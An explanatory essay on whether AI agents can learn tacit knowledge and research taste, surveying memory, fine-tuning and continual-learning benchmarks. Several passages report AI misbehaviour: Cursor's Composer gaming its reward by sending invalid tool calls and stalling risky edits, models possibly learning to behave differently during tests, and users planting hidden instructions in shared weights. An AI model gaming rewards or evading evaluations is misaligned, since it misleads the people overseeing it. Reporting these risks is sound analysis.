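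Collins concluded that all knowledge, however pure, rests partly on tacit rules that may be impossible to formulate. His evidence better supports the weaker claim that much of this knowledge could have been stated but wasn't. Once somebody had noticed the transformer or tried the banister rail, one sentence was enough to pass it on. Some of it went unstated because the laboratories were competing, and Collins is frank about this secrecy. He also says that a new, experimental field probably illustrated his thesis unusually well. Theoretical physicists in other studies thought they got little from informal sources, though he suspects that people don't notice much of what they pick up.

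*Tacit Knowledge, Trust and the Q of Sapphire* (Collins, 2001) describes Russian measurements of how slowly vibrations die away in sapphire. Western groups first managed to repeat them in the summer of 1999, about 20 years later, and Collins attributes at least some of the delay to missing tacit knowledge.

An AI agent that knew the TEA laser only from the literature would have been in the same position as the groups that failed. The people in those groups could learn continually, but they lacked access to a working laser and to someone who had built one. An agent with that access and good notes could have recorded that the laser's transformer mattered. The study is therefore strong evidence that experimental work needs contact with the experiment, but much weaker evidence that the learner's weights have to change.

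### When an expert's intuition deserves trust

Herbert Simon, who worked on both psychology and AI, wrote that intuition is "nothing more and nothing less than recognition." In his account, a cue in the situation brings back an answer from memory. In 1973, he and William Chase had shown chess players a position from a real game for five seconds and asked them to rebuild it from memory. A master placed most of the pieces correctly, and a beginner only a few. When the pieces were arranged at random, the master's advantage almost disappeared, which suggests that he had been recognising familiar groups of pieces.

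If Simon is right, experts cannot explain their intuitions because the answer comes to mind without the steps that led to it. His account gives no reason to think that only people can reach answers this way, since a neural network can also store patterns and respond to them. It does imply that the patterns must first be acquired, usually through a great deal of practice.

Practice can also teach people things that aren't true. In *Conditions for Intuitive Expertise* (2009), Daniel Kahneman and Gary Klein asked when intuition gained through practice can be trusted. Kahneman had spent much of his career studying errors of judgement, and Klein had studied firefighters and other professionals whose quick decisions were often right. They agreed on two conditions. The environment must have stable links between the cues a person can observe and what happens next. The person must also have had a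 proper chance to learn those links, through long practice with prompt, clear feedback.

A regular environment can still involve chance. In *Expertise*, Jason Collins gives poker as an example of an uncertain game that people can learn. He contrasts it with the stock market, where public information is of little use for predicting prices because the prices should already reflect it. Kahneman and Klein say that an expert's confidence doesn't help to tell the two situations apart, because people without real skill often don't know they lack it.

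Experts can sometimes describe the cues they rely on if someone helps them. In 1993, Beth Crandall and Karen Getchell-Reiter reported on nurses who could often tell that a newborn had a dangerous infection before the blood test came back positive. At first the nurses could not explain how they knew. When interviewers went through particular cases with them in detail, the nurses described a range of signs, some of which weren't in the medical literature.

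Research taste meets the two conditions poorly. A chess player sees the outcome of thousands of games, while a scientist may see twenty or thirty projects through, each over several years. She never learns what would have come of the projects she turned down. Luck, funding and the work of rival groups also affect the result. Suppose, to use invented numbers, that one project in five succeeds for an average researcher and three in ten for someone with much better taste. After twenty projects, they would have four and six successes on average, but the average researcher would reach six or more by luck about one time in five. Telling them apart reliably would take over a hundred projects. A scientist has the same difficulty judging her own taste. The field also changes, so cues she learned early in her career may later mislead her.

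Some of what looks like taste in senior scientists may therefore be luck and confidence. This matters for the comparison with AI because people who argue that machines lack taste tend to assume that humans have it.

Taste in smaller decisions is easier to learn because the feedback comes sooner. The biologist finds out within days whether a plate was worth running again. Neel Nanda, an AI researcher who has written advice for junior colleagues on acquiring taste, points out that researchers can learn much more from each piece of experience than whether it succeeded. They can predict how an experiment will turn out, check the prediction, keep a log, and review each phase of the project for what went right or wrong. One project can then teach them many small lessons, most of them long before anyone knows whether the topic was a good choice.

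Students can develop taste faster with a mentor, who can give an opinion within minutes on an idea that might take two years to test, though they will also learn the mentor's mistakes. If AI takes over the small projects on which students practise, fewer people may get this training. An AI agent can also make predictions, keep a log and ask for criticism, but it is harder to get it to absorb a lesson well enough to use it unprompted in a situation its log didn't describe.

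### Learning from examples without rules

When people had to write out every rule a machine followed, it was reasonable to conclude that machines could not learn what experts could not state. *The Economics of Generative AI* (Brynjolfsson and Li, 2024) describes the expert systems of the 1980s, for which engineers interviewed experts and turned their answers into hundreds or thousands of "if…then" rules. These systems helped to diagnose diseases and recommend loans, but they had limited commercial success.

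A neural network learns from examples, so its developers don't need to interview experts. Nobody has to write down what makes a face recognisable. Face recognition, Polanyi's own example of knowledge people can't put into words, is now ordinary software.

This kind of learning requires records of what experts saw and did, plus some indication of whether it worked. These requirements resemble Kahneman and Klein's conditions for people. A network usually needs far more examples than a person, but it can learn from the experience of thousands of people at once.

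*Generative AI at Work* (Brynjolfsson, Li and Raymond, 2023) studied 5,172 customer support workers, most of them in the Philippines, who answered technical questions by chat for a large American software company. An assistant built on GPT-3, an early large language model, suggested replies that the workers could use, edit or ignore. Its developer had trained it on past conversations labelled with their outcomes, and gave extra weight to conversations by top performers. Top performers did things that are hard to put into a manual, such as asking more questions before offering a solution, which saved them from solving the wrong problem.

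The company gave workers access to the assistant at different times, mainly in the autumn and winter of 2020–21. Brynjolfsson and colleagues could therefore compare the change in each worker's results after getting access with the results of workers who did not yet have it. Across about three million chats, access raised the number of problems a worker solved per hour by 15%. The least skilled fifth gained 36%, while the most skilled fifth had no significant gain overall and the quality of their work fell slightly. Workers with two months' experience and the assistant did as well as workers with more than six months' experience and no assistant.

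This is what one would expect if the assistant had learned the best workers' habits and passed them on. Two other results support the same explanation. First, less skilled workers began to write more like skilled ones, with the similarity between the two groups' chats rising from 0.55 to 0.61 on a scale from 0 to 1. Brynjolfsson and colleagues call this only suggestive, because the topics of the chats may also have changed. Second, when the assistant broke down, people who had used it for several months still finished chats faster than they had before they got it, at least if they had followed its suggestions closely. These estimates are noisy, but they suggest that workers had learned something they could use on their own.

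Some of the gain probably came from the assistant's links to technical documents and its improvements to the workers' English, rather than from tacit knowledge. Managers chose who got access first, which could have skewed the results, but a randomised pilot with about 50 workers produced similar ones. The study covers one tool at one company whose products changed little. The assistant made no suggestions on topics where it had too few examples.

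A later randomised experiment had less encouraging results. In *Generative AI in Action*, Ni, Wang and colleagues (2026) studied 5,940 fairly new support workers at Alibaba, about half of whom received an AI assistant for four weeks in early 2024. Access to the assistant cut the time they took to identify a customer's problem by 7.9% and the length of the whole chat by 1.1%, and it slightly raised customers' ratings, but customers returned with the same problem just as often. The weakest workers again gained the most, while the top fifth received lower ratings and had more customers come back. Ni and colleagues suspect that the tool disrupted how the best workers handled several chats at once.

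The assistant at Alibaba seems to have improved how workers dealt with customers more than how often they solved the problem, though fairly standard procedures may have left little room for better solutions. The two studies show that software can spread some of the skill that workers cannot put into words when there are records of millions of attempts and the outcome of each is known within hours or days. Research has far fewer attempts, and published papers usually leave out the failed ones and the reasons for choosing the topic.

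### Know-how, perception and taste

Much of a laboratory's tacit knowledge is local know-how, such as which incubator runs warm or which transformer makes the laser work. Most of it can be put into a sentence once somebody has noticed it, but there is a lot of it and it keeps changing. Patel writes that people do a hundred things a day that require judgement and context they picked up on the job, and that these differ from day to day even for the same person. A developer cannot train a model for all of them in advance. But an agent that could read the laboratory's messages and instrument logs might learn many of them as a new employee does. An AI will very likely lack local know-how when it arrives, but it is much less clear that it needs new weights to acquire it.

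Handling equipment is an exception. In *Tacit Knowledge, Replication, Expertise, and Democracy*, Collins and Evans use the term "somatic" for the bodily knowledge that people need to build and work with apparatus. Neither a person nor a machine can get this knowledge from reading. A robot could practise, but it would need a great many attempts or a good simulator, and meanwhile the laboratory still needs a person to handle the equipment.

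In principle, the argument that tacit knowledge keeps human workers necessary is weakest for perceptual skills. The biologist told Patel about deciding whether a dot on a slide is a macrophage, a task much like recognising a face. She may be unable to state her cues, but a large enough set of slides with her answers would contain them. A chemical stain for a protein found in macrophages could often check those answers too. But she usually looks at the slide, decides and moves on without recording her answer.

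Patel himself objected to the cost of building a training pipeline for each small task. He quotes the AI researcher Beren Millidge, who compares today's spending to the era of expert systems. By Millidge's account, companies pay billions of dollars to PhDs, doctors and other experts for questions, example answers and worked reasoning. The comparison is fair on expense, though examples can convey things that the rules in expert systems could not. If AI agents could build the pipelines themselves, the main remaining cost would be the biologist's time labelling slides. People may keep perceptual work for years in laboratories where the labelling isn't worth paying for, but this depends on prices, which can change quickly.

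Some writers think AI lacks research taste because it has no experiences at all. In Experimental History's *Infinite midwit*, a psychologist argues that developers can train a model on questions with checkable answers, but not on vague ones such as whether an idea is boring. He says the computer "can only read the cookbook; it can't taste the meal." He says whatever taste he has came from five years of boring his PhD adviser. The worst ideas bored the adviser immediately and half-decent ones bored him within a few hours, but he is still interested in the best.

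The story weakens the argument, because it describes a kind of training. The student proposed ideas, got a graded response to most of them within hours, and gradually learned to predict it. A ranking of the ideas would be enough to learn from, even if, as he objects, nobody can put a number on how glazed the adviser's eyes were. A model might predict boredom without ever being bored. His evidence that models have not learned to do this is that he finds their prose unengaging. He may well be right about the prose, but it is weak evidence about their judgement of experiments.

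The argument also has a social version. Taber (2013), reviewing a book by Harry Collins, explains Collins's view that some tacit knowledge belongs to a society, and that people can draw on it in ways that machines cannot. In Physics Today's *Q&A* (2021), Collins says that science is "more about learning a language or culture" than about passing on information. That comparison now counts against the argument, since language is one of the things that machines have learned best from examples. However, a model learns mainly from what a community writes down, and physicists don't usually publish their opinions about which results to ignore.

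In *The Future of Taste*, Drago argues that taste is hard to train into AI because the feedback is hard to get. He defines taste as an opinionated vision of what something should be, with the judgement and conviction to pursue it without obvious evidence that it will succeed. To train that in business, a developer might have to let a model found companies and wait to see how they did. Drago is unsure how long this difficulty will protect people. A paper by Aidan Toner-Rodgers, which a reader cited in support of Drago's argument, should carry no weight because MIT said in May 2025 that it had no confidence in the data. The paper reported that AI helped scientists most when they had good judgement of their own.

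Lack of feedback is a real obstacle to learning how to make large decisions, such as which problem deserves the next five years. The claim that AI will struggle is stronger for these decisions than for the macrophage example, but human skill is also least certain here. A model has one advantage in that it can learn from the outcomes of millions of published projects, while a scientist sees a few dozen of her own. However, the published record is biased towards successful work and rarely shows what an idea looked like before anyone knew the result. Better records may become available, because an AI agent's software can log every dead end, whereas people seldom write down the ideas they drop.

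## How AI agents can keep what they learn

A log of failed approaches is useful only if it changes what the agent does later. In the update formula from *Continual Learning Exam*, new experience can change the model's weights, $\theta$, or what the agent's software stores, $s$. If the weights are frozen, only $s$ can change, but it can include text, pictures, compressed memories, programs and tools.

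### Which products learn from use

Most AI products in December 2026 change only $s$. Wilf-Townsend (2025), in *When AI Models Can Continually Learn*, noted that several companies' assistants carried facts about a user from one session to the next, but that no company had released a general-purpose model that updates itself through everyday use. That still seems to be true. Gradient Flow's *Why do our AI models stop learning the second we deploy them?* counts more than 20 startups whose business depends on learning after release. The learning that already reaches customers consists mostly of saved memories and revised instructions, with a person approving the changes.

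The programming tool Cursor is the clearest exception. *Improving Composer through real-time RL* (Jackson, Trapani and colleagues) describes how the company could release a new version of Composer, the model behind its coding agent, as often as every five hours. Cursor gathers billions of tokens from users' sessions, turns the users' responses into rewards and uses these to adjust all the model's weights. It then tests whether the new version has become worse at something else, and releases it if the results are good. Because the cycle is short, the model learns from its own recent behaviour and not from an older version's. In trials with users, the gains were small but measurable.

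This is learning from use, and it changes the weights, so some deployed AI does learn continually. But it is still far from what the biologist does. The reward signal is so noisy that Cursor needs large batches to see any progress, and one programmer's correction has almost no effect among everyone else's. Composer gets a little better at satisfying programmers in general, but no firm gets a model that has learned from what went wrong in that firm's code. Jackson and colleagues were still exploring versions for particular organisations.

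The five-hour figure dates from March 2026. In May, Cursor introduced Composer 2.5, built on an open model from the Chinese company Moonshot. SpaceX completed its $60 billion purchase of Cursor in August, according to The Information's *Inside Musk's First Address to Cursor*. *Cursor has been officially Grok-ified* (Bonifacic, 2026) reported that the product became Grok Build at the end of November. It is unclear whether SpaceX kept the same schedule.

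### Keeping lessons outside the weights

The simplest way to keep a lesson is to leave it in the context window, where it takes effect immediately and keeps its exact wording. *Memory-Centric Continual Learning for AI Agents* (2026), a survey of agent memory, describes the drawbacks. The lesson lasts only as long as the session. A model's performance can also drop sharply as its context grows, depending partly on where the relevant passage sits. Summarising makes room but permanently discards details. A longer window postpones these problems and costs more to run.

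Written notes outlast the session. Some are plain records. Others are skill files, which hold instructions for one kind of task, and the software loads them when that task comes up. Suppose an agent in the biologist's laboratory runs an assay, a standard laboratory test, and it fails on two days when the room is at 32 °C. The agent writes in its file, "This assay fails above 30 °C." To be useful, the note must pass four gates that the survey describes. It must survive when the agent next tidies the file, and a later search must find it. The model must use it in planning, and the plan must turn out better as a result.

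The search can easily fail. Once the file has thousands of entries, newer ones may push the note so far down the results that it never comes up, which the survey calls functional forgetting. The agent may also never search for the note, for example if it plans a July experiment in a room without air conditioning and the plan doesn't mention temperature. The note may also be wrong, if both failures came from a bad batch of reagent and the heat was a coincidence. A person who reads the file can correct or delete the line, and every later session gets the correction.

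A compressed memory stores the numbers that each layer of the model computed while reading a text, instead of the text itself. In 2025, Sabri Eyuboglu and colleagues proposed Cartridges, a method that replaces the numbers for a long collection of documents with a much smaller set. The method has the model generate practice conversations about the documents, then adjusts the smaller set until the model's next-word predictions nearly match those it makes with the full documents in view. Later sessions load this smaller set, called a Cartridge, instead of the documents.

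A Cartridge saves computer memory, but a person cannot read it or correct individual facts in it. Memories of this kind also work only with the model that produced them. If the developer replaces that model, the laboratory has to remake all its Cartridges, so it should keep the original documents.

Byrnes objected that notes re-enter the model at the bottom layer, so the model has to work them out again. A Cartridge partly avoids this because it supplies trained numbers at every layer. But the training only makes the model behave as it would with the documents in its context window. If the model could not understand linear algebra from a textbook, it would not understand it from a perfect Cartridge of that textbook either.

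An agent can also change the programs around its model. It could write a script that reads the incubator's thermometer and refuses to start the assay above 30 °C. The script works whether or not the model remembers the lesson. Gradient Flow describes companies similarly turning failures into automatic tests or better tools. But a program applies its rule even where the rule makes no sense. A bad tool can spoil every later session, and an agent with thousands of tools may struggle to pick the right one.

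### Writing a lesson into the weights

Fine-tuning means training a finished model further on new material. One sentence about an assay gives it very little to practise on, so the developer would first have a model turn the note into many questions and answers, such as whether to go ahead when the incubator reads 33 °C. In a variant called context distillation, the model with the note in view serves as the teacher, and the same model without the note is the student. Training moves the student's weights from $\theta$ to $\theta'$ until, for each question $x$,

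$$\pi_{\theta'}(\cdot \mid x) \approx \pi_\theta(\cdot \mid c, x)$$

where $c$ is the note. The student then answers as if it had the note in front of it. It no longer depends on a search, so it might think of the temperature even when planning that July experiment.

For a lesson this simple and local, the note is better than a weight update. If the laboratory switches to a heat-tolerant enzyme, someone can delete the note, whereas an update spreads the lesson over many weights and leaves no record of where it came from. The update may also make the model advise against 37 °C for assays that run well at that temperature. The survey *Memory-Centric Continual Learning for AI Agents* reports that even successful edits to single facts can damage unrelated abilities, and that repeated updates can turn a model's own errors into lasting behaviour.

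Distillation has the same limit as a Cartridge, since the teacher is a frozen model reading a text, but a developer can repeat it. Once a concept is in the weights, the model may need fewer layers to recall it, leaving more layers for the next concept. Repeated distillation might then do for a model what weeks of study do for someone learning linear algebra. This is a conjecture, but it addresses Byrnes's argument more directly than better notes would, because distillation changes the weights, which he says is necessary.

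Developers have several ways to limit the damage to other abilities. They can mix old training examples in with the new ones, but *Improving Sparse Memory Finetuning* (2026) objects that this makes poor use of data and raises privacy concerns. They can also leave the original weights alone and train a small removable addition, called a LoRA adapter (for "low-rank adaptation"). Where the model has a table of weights $W$, the adapter adds the product of two thin tables:

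$$W' = W + BA$$

If $W$ has 4,096 rows and 4,096 columns, and the short sides of $B$ and $A$ are each 8 numbers long, the adapter has about 65,000 numbers to train, compared with nearly 17 million in $W$.

Another method trains only the weights that can change with the least harm to what the model already knows. *Continual Learning via Sparse Memory Finetuning* (2025) uses a model with a memory layer of a million slots. For each token, each part of the layer reads only a few dozen of them. Training every slot the model reads for the new material still causes catastrophic forgetting, because some of those slots serve many other purposes. The method therefore gives high scores to slots the model reads often for the new material but rarely for ordinary text, and trains only the highest-scoring slots.

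The scoring comes from search engines, which rate words in the same way. Suppose, with invented numbers, that slot A accounts for 4% of the memory reads in the assay material but also appears in 900 of 1,000 batches of ordinary text. Slot B accounts for only 1% of the reads and appears in just four batches. In the usual form of the calculation, the scores are

$$A: 0.04 \times \ln\frac{1001}{901} \approx 0.004 \qquad B: 0.01 \times \ln\frac{1001}{5} \approx 0.053$$

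so slot B gets the update. This suits a fact about one assay. It looks less suitable for a lesson such as "be suspicious of very clean results", which bears on nearly everything a scientist reads and may have no rarely used slots of its own. *Improving Sparse Memory Finetuning* adds such layers to existing open models and proposes a different scoring rule.

A second network, called a hypernetwork, can also produce the update. In *Doc-to-LoRA* (2026), the frozen model reads a document, and the hypernetwork converts the model's internal activity into an adapter. With the adapter attached, the model can answer questions without the document. *Latent Merger* (2026) explains that the hypernetwork learns in advance to approximate context distillation, so a new document needs only a single pass instead of its own training run. The system processes long documents in chunks and combines the results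 into a larger adapter.

The method is still limited. Doc-to-LoRA treats each layer separately, so *Encode Once, Answer Many* (2026) proposes a network that generates the adapter for all the layers together. *Internalizer* (2026) applies the approach to a model with 284 billion parameters, twenty times larger than any model it was applied to before. It handles documents of up to 4,096 tokens, perhaps ten pages, and its developers have yet to train it on real tasks.

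*vSFT* (2026) uses a hypernetwork to turn a supervisor's comments into weight updates while an agent is working. The comments can be kept as text, so someone could edit one, for example by changing "30" to "34", and generate a new adapter. This gives weight updates some of the convenience of written notes, but the supervisor has to be able to put the lesson into words.

In the self-repair experiment by Fan and colleagues, the model wrote its own update. It had access to its weights and graded answers, and it could run itself to test changes. One edit also made an undamaged model more accurate on new problems. Smaller models from the same family either made no edit or broke themselves, so this method seems to need both a capable model and answers that someone has graded.

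Periodic consolidation stores what an agent learns both in external memory and in the model's weights. Dorovatas, Schwerin and colleagues (2026) propose in *Position* that an agent keep new experience in external memory while it works. During occasional quiet periods, it would replay those memories, train the model on what they have in common and discard some of the details. They compare this to the brain, where the hippocampus stores events quickly and the cortex learns from them gradually, often during sleep. The assay note would remain in external memory, but if two years of notes showed that one supplier's enzymes kept failing in warm rooms, training might add that pattern to the weights.

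This is more a plan than a working system. The agent would need a good rule for deciding which notes to consolidate into its weights, because consolidating a coincidence would turn it into a lasting error. It would also need a way to settle conflicts between an old habit in the weights and a newer note.

### A lesson nobody can state

When the biologist decides to rerun a plate, the agent may ask why, and she may say only that it looked wrong. The agent can store that sentence and find it later, but the model can't use it. A more persistent agent might go through particular plates with her, as the interviewers did with the nurses, and learn that a haze near the edge is a bad sign. That would help, but she probably also relies on cues the interview wouldn't reveal.

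The agent could also save a photograph of every plate with the biologist's decision, then put some of these into the context next to a new plate. The model might pick up the pattern without being given a rule. If there were 5,000 photographs at 1,500 tokens each, a million-token window would hold fewer than 700 of them and nothing else, so the software would have to choose the ones most like the new plate. Choosing well would require knowing which similarities matter, which is most of what the biologist knows.

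Fine-tuning could use all 5,000 to adjust the weights until the model's decisions matched hers, and nobody would have to name the cues. The model would also copy her mistakes, unless the records showed which of the repeated plates had really been bad. The update formula covers both cases, but when the pictures stay in $s$ the model has to find the pattern afresh each time, whereas fine-tuning makes the pattern part of $\theta$.

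*Prosaic Continual Learning* argues that context and memory can replace weight updates for most practical purposes. That seems right for the assay and for much of what colleagues in a laboratory tell each other. *Are We in a Continual Learning Overhang?* suggests that learning in the weights could form abstractions the model did not have before. The plates are weak support for this, because they show only that weights can absorb more examples than a context can hold, and learning to recognise a bad plate is far from inventing a concept.

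### Why developers hold back from constant updates

Cursor's updates show that frequent weight changes are technically possible, at least for one kind of work. Much of the difficulty is deciding what the model should learn from a session. At first, Cursor discarded examples in which Composer sent an invalid command to a tool. Composer then learned to send invalid commands on tasks it was likely to fail, which avoided the penalty for failing. It also learned to put off risky edits by asking the user questions, because it wasn't penalized for code it hadn't written. Cursor noticed that the number of edits was falling and changed the reward.

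Programming is a favourable case because users usually respond within an hour. Jackson and colleagues expect longer tasks to bring less frequent but clearer feedback, because users will judge a finished result. In a biology laboratory, the result may take days, and a failed experiment doesn't show whether the idea, the technique or the reagent was at fault.

Continual updates make it harder to keep a model from losing abilities. Cursor tests each version before release, but tests cover only the abilities someone thought to check. Transformer warns that, with enough updates, even well-meaning users would probably make a model forget its initial training. Malicious users could do more harm. In the Dwarkesh Podcast essay on continual learning, Patel asks how a developer that pools lessons from all its users would stop some of those users from planting hidden instructions in the shared model.

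Pooling also raises privacy problems. A drug company would not want its failed compounds to influence a model its competitors use. Separate weights for each customer would avoid this, but Patel points out that a server handles one set of weights efficiently only when thousands of requests use it at once. He estimates that a single user with a fully separate model might need over a hundred times as much computing for the same work. Small adapters could avoid most of that extra computing, because many customers can share the model underneath. If a lesson needs changes throughout the weights, though, large organisations will be able to afford a separate model long before a single laboratory can.

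Safety tests mostly assume a fixed model. The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative's *When AI Systems Learn During Deployment, Our Safety Evaluations Break* (2026) describes a hypothetical coding assistant that passes its tests and then keeps learning. Users who object to a refusal usually have a legitimate reason, so the assistant gradually learns to refuse less. After six months, the test results no longer describe how it behaves, although nobody attacked it. Repeated testing may not solve the problem, because the model could also learn how to behave during tests. According to the keynote lecture *What happens after we solve continual learning?* (2025), many methods for training models to behave well also assume a single, static model.

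Legal responsibility also becomes harder to assign. In Wilf-Townsend's example, a developer takes care to prevent its model from discriminating, another company adapts the model for insurers, and an insurance agent then unintentionally teaches it to discriminate. Any of the three might be liable.

The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative compares removing a harmful pattern from a model's weights to brain surgery, whereas a harmful document can just be thrown away. The comparison fits adapters less well, because software can remove a whole adapter at once. A developer can also return to an earlier version of the model, but this loses everything the model has learned since. Automatic tests can keep up with fast updates, as Cursor's do, but experts who test by hand whether a model will help with biological weapons cannot start again every five hours. Patel suggests that governments inspect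 companies monthly or quarterly instead.

Several of these obstacles matter less inside the AI companies. A company that updates an agent for its own researchers has no customers' secrets to mix up and few malicious users. It would still need a good learning signal and ways to detect lost abilities. AI companies could therefore be using weight updates for research work some time before these updates reach the public.

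### What research taste would require

Each route could carry some research taste, but none gets it merely by storing more.

| Route | What it would need |
|---|---|
| Longer context | Room for years of decisions and their results, and a model that can weigh them together |
| Notes and skill files | Judgement that someone can put into words, and a search that finds a relevant case even when it looks different on the surface |
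| Compressed memories | Practice at choosing between projects, beyond questions about what documents contain |
| Software and tools | A cheap test that predicts whether an idea is worth pursuing |
| Fine-tuning | Many recorded decisions, including ideas that people rejected, with some evidence of which were right |
| Sparse memory layers | The same records, and judgement that fits into a small set of slots |
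| A second network that writes updates | Training on cases where a record of earlier decisions led to better later ones |
| Periodic consolidation | A way to tell a real pattern from luck before it goes into the weights |

Nearly all of these depend on knowing how decisions turned out. Faster updates do not help with that, because even if a model can change every five hours, it still takes three years to find out whether a three-year project was a good idea. Running many agents at once would produce more results, but not sooner. Smaller decisions get feedback sooner, so a few hundred agents could collect thousands of results on them in a month. An agent would probably acquire this everyday part of research taste first.

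## Tests of whether agents improve with experience

An agent can do well on a long series of tasks without learning anything from them. Its model may have been able to do the work from the start, or the later tasks may be easier. To measure what memory contributes, an experimenter has to compare the agent with an identical one that does the same tasks but has its memory wiped before each one.

Comparing an agent with an identical one whose memory has been wiped shows how much the agent gained from experience. Suppose an agent solves 40% of tasks on its first attempts and 55% when the same kinds of task return later with new details. If the wiped copy solves 45% of the returning tasks, perhaps because they happened to be easier, then memory contributed 10 points of the 15-point increase, and the other 5 had nothing to do with learning. If the returning tasks had been harder, the agent might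 have stayed at 40% while the wiped copy fell to 30%, which would also be a 10-point gain from memory.

Asawa, Glaze and colleagues (2026), in *Continual Learning Bench*, express this difference as a share of the improvement that was still possible:

$$\text{gain} = \frac{\bar r_{\text{memory}} - \bar r_{\text{wiped}}}{r_{\max} - \bar r_{\text{wiped}}}$$

Here $\bar r$ is the average score with or without memory, and $r_{\max}$ is the highest possible average. In the example, the gain is 10 points out of a possible 55, or about 18%. Dividing by the possible gain makes it fairer to compare a strong agent with a weak one, since the strong agent has fewer points left to gain.

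Even a large and careful test reveals little about learning unless it compares the agent with a copy whose memory has been wiped. *Continual Learning Exam*, which lacks this comparison, contains 120 tasks, each with five assignments from one job, and an agent must pass each assignment to unlock the next. In one task, a team builds chips around an old version of an open-source processor core. The agent first finds out which later bug fixes matter to the team, and in the last assignment it uses tests from the earlier ones to write notices to customers about faults in chips already sold. The best agent, Claude Opus 5 running in the Claude Code software, passed 47.67% of the 600 assignments, with one hint and one resubmission after each failure.

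That figure reflects both ability and learning. The median agent passed the first assignment in 62.5% of tasks and all five in 8.3%. An agent that learned nothing and had a 62.5% chance of passing each assignment would pass all five about 9.5% of the time ($0.625^5$). But later assignments have longer checklists, so an agent that learned just enough to keep up could produce similar figures. The exam's developers say that a separate run with memory resets would show how much the retained knowledge helped.

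The survey *Memory-Centric Continual Learning for AI Agents* warns that adding memory can also give an agent a longer context or more computing time, which may improve its results even if it has learned nothing. It argues that a real gain must last through delays and other work, carry over to tasks beyond the remembered ones, and be revisable when the world changes. In the 2026 tests, agents were mostly better at keeping a gain than at carrying it over or revising it.

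### When the same tasks return

The idea that a frozen model could improve through memory is a few years old. *CLIN* (2023) describes an agent that attempted simulated science tasks, such as growing a plant, and updated a written memory between attempts. On repeated attempts at the same task, it scored 23 points higher than an earlier agent that reflected on its mistakes. Its memory also raised its scores on first attempts at new tasks by 13 points.

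Tablan, Taylor and Bernhem (2026), in *Learning on the Job*, ran a harder test in a simulated bank. An agent had to serve customers by following policies scattered across about 700 searchable documents. It worked through the same 97 tasks in four rounds. After each conversation, it could save a rule of the form "when this happens, do that". In one version of the test, it found out only whether it had succeeded. In another, it also received the correct sequence of actions after a failure.

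| Average success over four attempts | No memory | Told only whether it succeeded | Given the correct actions after a failure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral Large | 6.4% | 10.3% | 17.0% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 24.8% | not tested | 39.7% |

With corrections, Mistral Large succeeded 2.6 times as often as it did without memory. Of the 84 tasks it had never solved without memory, it solved 22 at least once with corrections, and five when it learned only whether it had succeeded. Researchers are usually closer to the second situation, because an experiment may fail without anyone supplying the steps that would have worked.

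One objection is that the agent had simply stored the answers. Tablan and colleagues reply that the simulated customer behaves differently each time, so the agent has to recognise when a rule applies. They also found that each model could use the other's notes. Mistral Large reached 28.9% with Sonnet's notes, well above its score with its own. This shows that the notes contained real information about the tasks, but it doesn't rule out stored answers, which would also help another model.

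The first round of attempts gives a better idea of what the agents learned, because by the last tasks an agent's memory already held lessons from most of the others. Yet Mistral Large with corrections solved 9 of the 97 tasks in that round, against 6 without memory, and Sonnet solved 26 against 22. Tablan and colleagues treat these differences as noise and suggest that each task depends on its own rule. Their study is therefore good evidence that a frozen agent can keep a correction and use it when the same situation returns, but almost no evidence of wider learning. They work for the company that makes the memory system, and they ran each condition once.

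*Continual-ARC* (Lenton, Arif and Mahmood, 2026) tested agents on puzzles in which a hidden rule turns one grid into another. Each of 25 puzzles came up eight times, each time with a new grid, so agents could reuse the rule but not their old answers. Agents received penalties for wrong answers and for demonstrations. Lenton and colleagues then tested the agents on fresh versions of the same puzzles and measured how much lower each agent's penalties were than those of a copy of it whose memory had been wiped.

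The baseline was a very simple program that kept every demonstration it had paid for and replayed it for free when the puzzle returned. This saved 37% with Qwen3.5-9B, a small model, and 44% with GLM-5.3 Flash. Ordinary agent software with a built-in memory did worse, saving nothing measurable with Qwen and 25% with GLM over three runs.

The results changed greatly when Lenton and colleagues told the agents to write a small program for each puzzle, check it against the demonstrations, and store it for reuse. GLM then saved 74%, and GPT-6 Luna saved between 62% and 72% across three kinds of agent software. Qwen still gained nothing measurable from its own notes, but it saved 34% when GLM wrote them. The stronger models could evidently reuse a rule, but without these instructions they seldom had the right one available when a puzzle returned.

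### When the tasks are new

A biologist rarely gets the same problem eight times, so it matters more whether experience with some problems helps with others. Asawa and colleagues designed six series of problems to test this. The problems in each series differ but share a structure that no model could know in advance. In one series, an agent answers 40 questions about a database that has oddly named tables and lists prices in cents for electronics and in dollars for everything else. The agent may run up to 15 queries per question and scores better if it uses fewer. An agent that works out the layout early should need far fewer queries later.

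The best agent, Claude Sonnet 4.6 with its whole history in the context window, achieved 25.4% of the possible improvement. More elaborate memory systems did not help much. With GPT-5.4, keeping the full history gave a gain of 20.1%, and a system that picks out relevant memories gave 20.2%. A notepad that the model edited itself gave 7.8%. A system that maintains a playbook of lessons gave 8.6% and cost more than three times as much as keeping the full history.

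Sonnet improved mainly at forecasting sales and mapping radio transmitters that go silent for long periods. It learned little in the software, poker and epidemiology series. The epidemiology series is the closest of the six to scientific research, because an agent has to draw conclusions across several studies, each with its own confounding factors. Experts had judged the shared structure learnable, but none of the agents found it. Asawa and colleagues think spurious correlations misled them.

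Results also depend on how deliberately designers link the tasks. *AGENTCL* (Shu, Jiménez Gutiérrez and colleagues, 2026) compared task series in which earlier solutions were meant to be reusable with series that had no such guarantee. Memory designs differed clearly only in the first kind. In the ordinary series and on held-out tasks, memory often helped little and sometimes made results worse. *ContinualSkillBench* has 100 linked subtasks in each of five domains, arranged in order of difficulty. Working through them in sequence generally helped, but how much varied widely by model and domain.

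*No Reset* (Froger, Bettini et al., 2026) used existing tests that were not designed to reward memory. It compared agents' results in one continuous session of up to 20 office tasks or 40 programming tasks with their results in fresh sessions on the same tasks. The two stronger models, Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4, succeeded about as often either way, while DeepSeek v4 Pro did worse in the continuous sessions, by 5.9 percentage points on average. All three models produced 20% to 60% less output there, and on the programming tasks they inspected fewer files because they were already familiar with the code.

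The test closest to research found something similar. In *From AutoResearch to Continual AutoResearch*, Qin, Deng and colleagues (2026) gave five agents series of machine learning problems, such as forecasting traffic or finding the equation behind noisy data. An agent had 30 minutes per problem to write code, run experiments and choose a final solution. A quarter of the way into that time, agents that remembered the earlier problems led copies whose memory had been wiped by an average of 24 points out of 100. By the deadline, the wiped copies had nearly caught up, trailing by 1.2 points.

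No agent with memory kept an advantage once Qin and colleagues adjusted for the time and quality of each agent's first working solution. Memory helped agents start faster but did not make them better at improving the solutions they had. A faster start is still useful to a laboratory, especially if each experiment is expensive.

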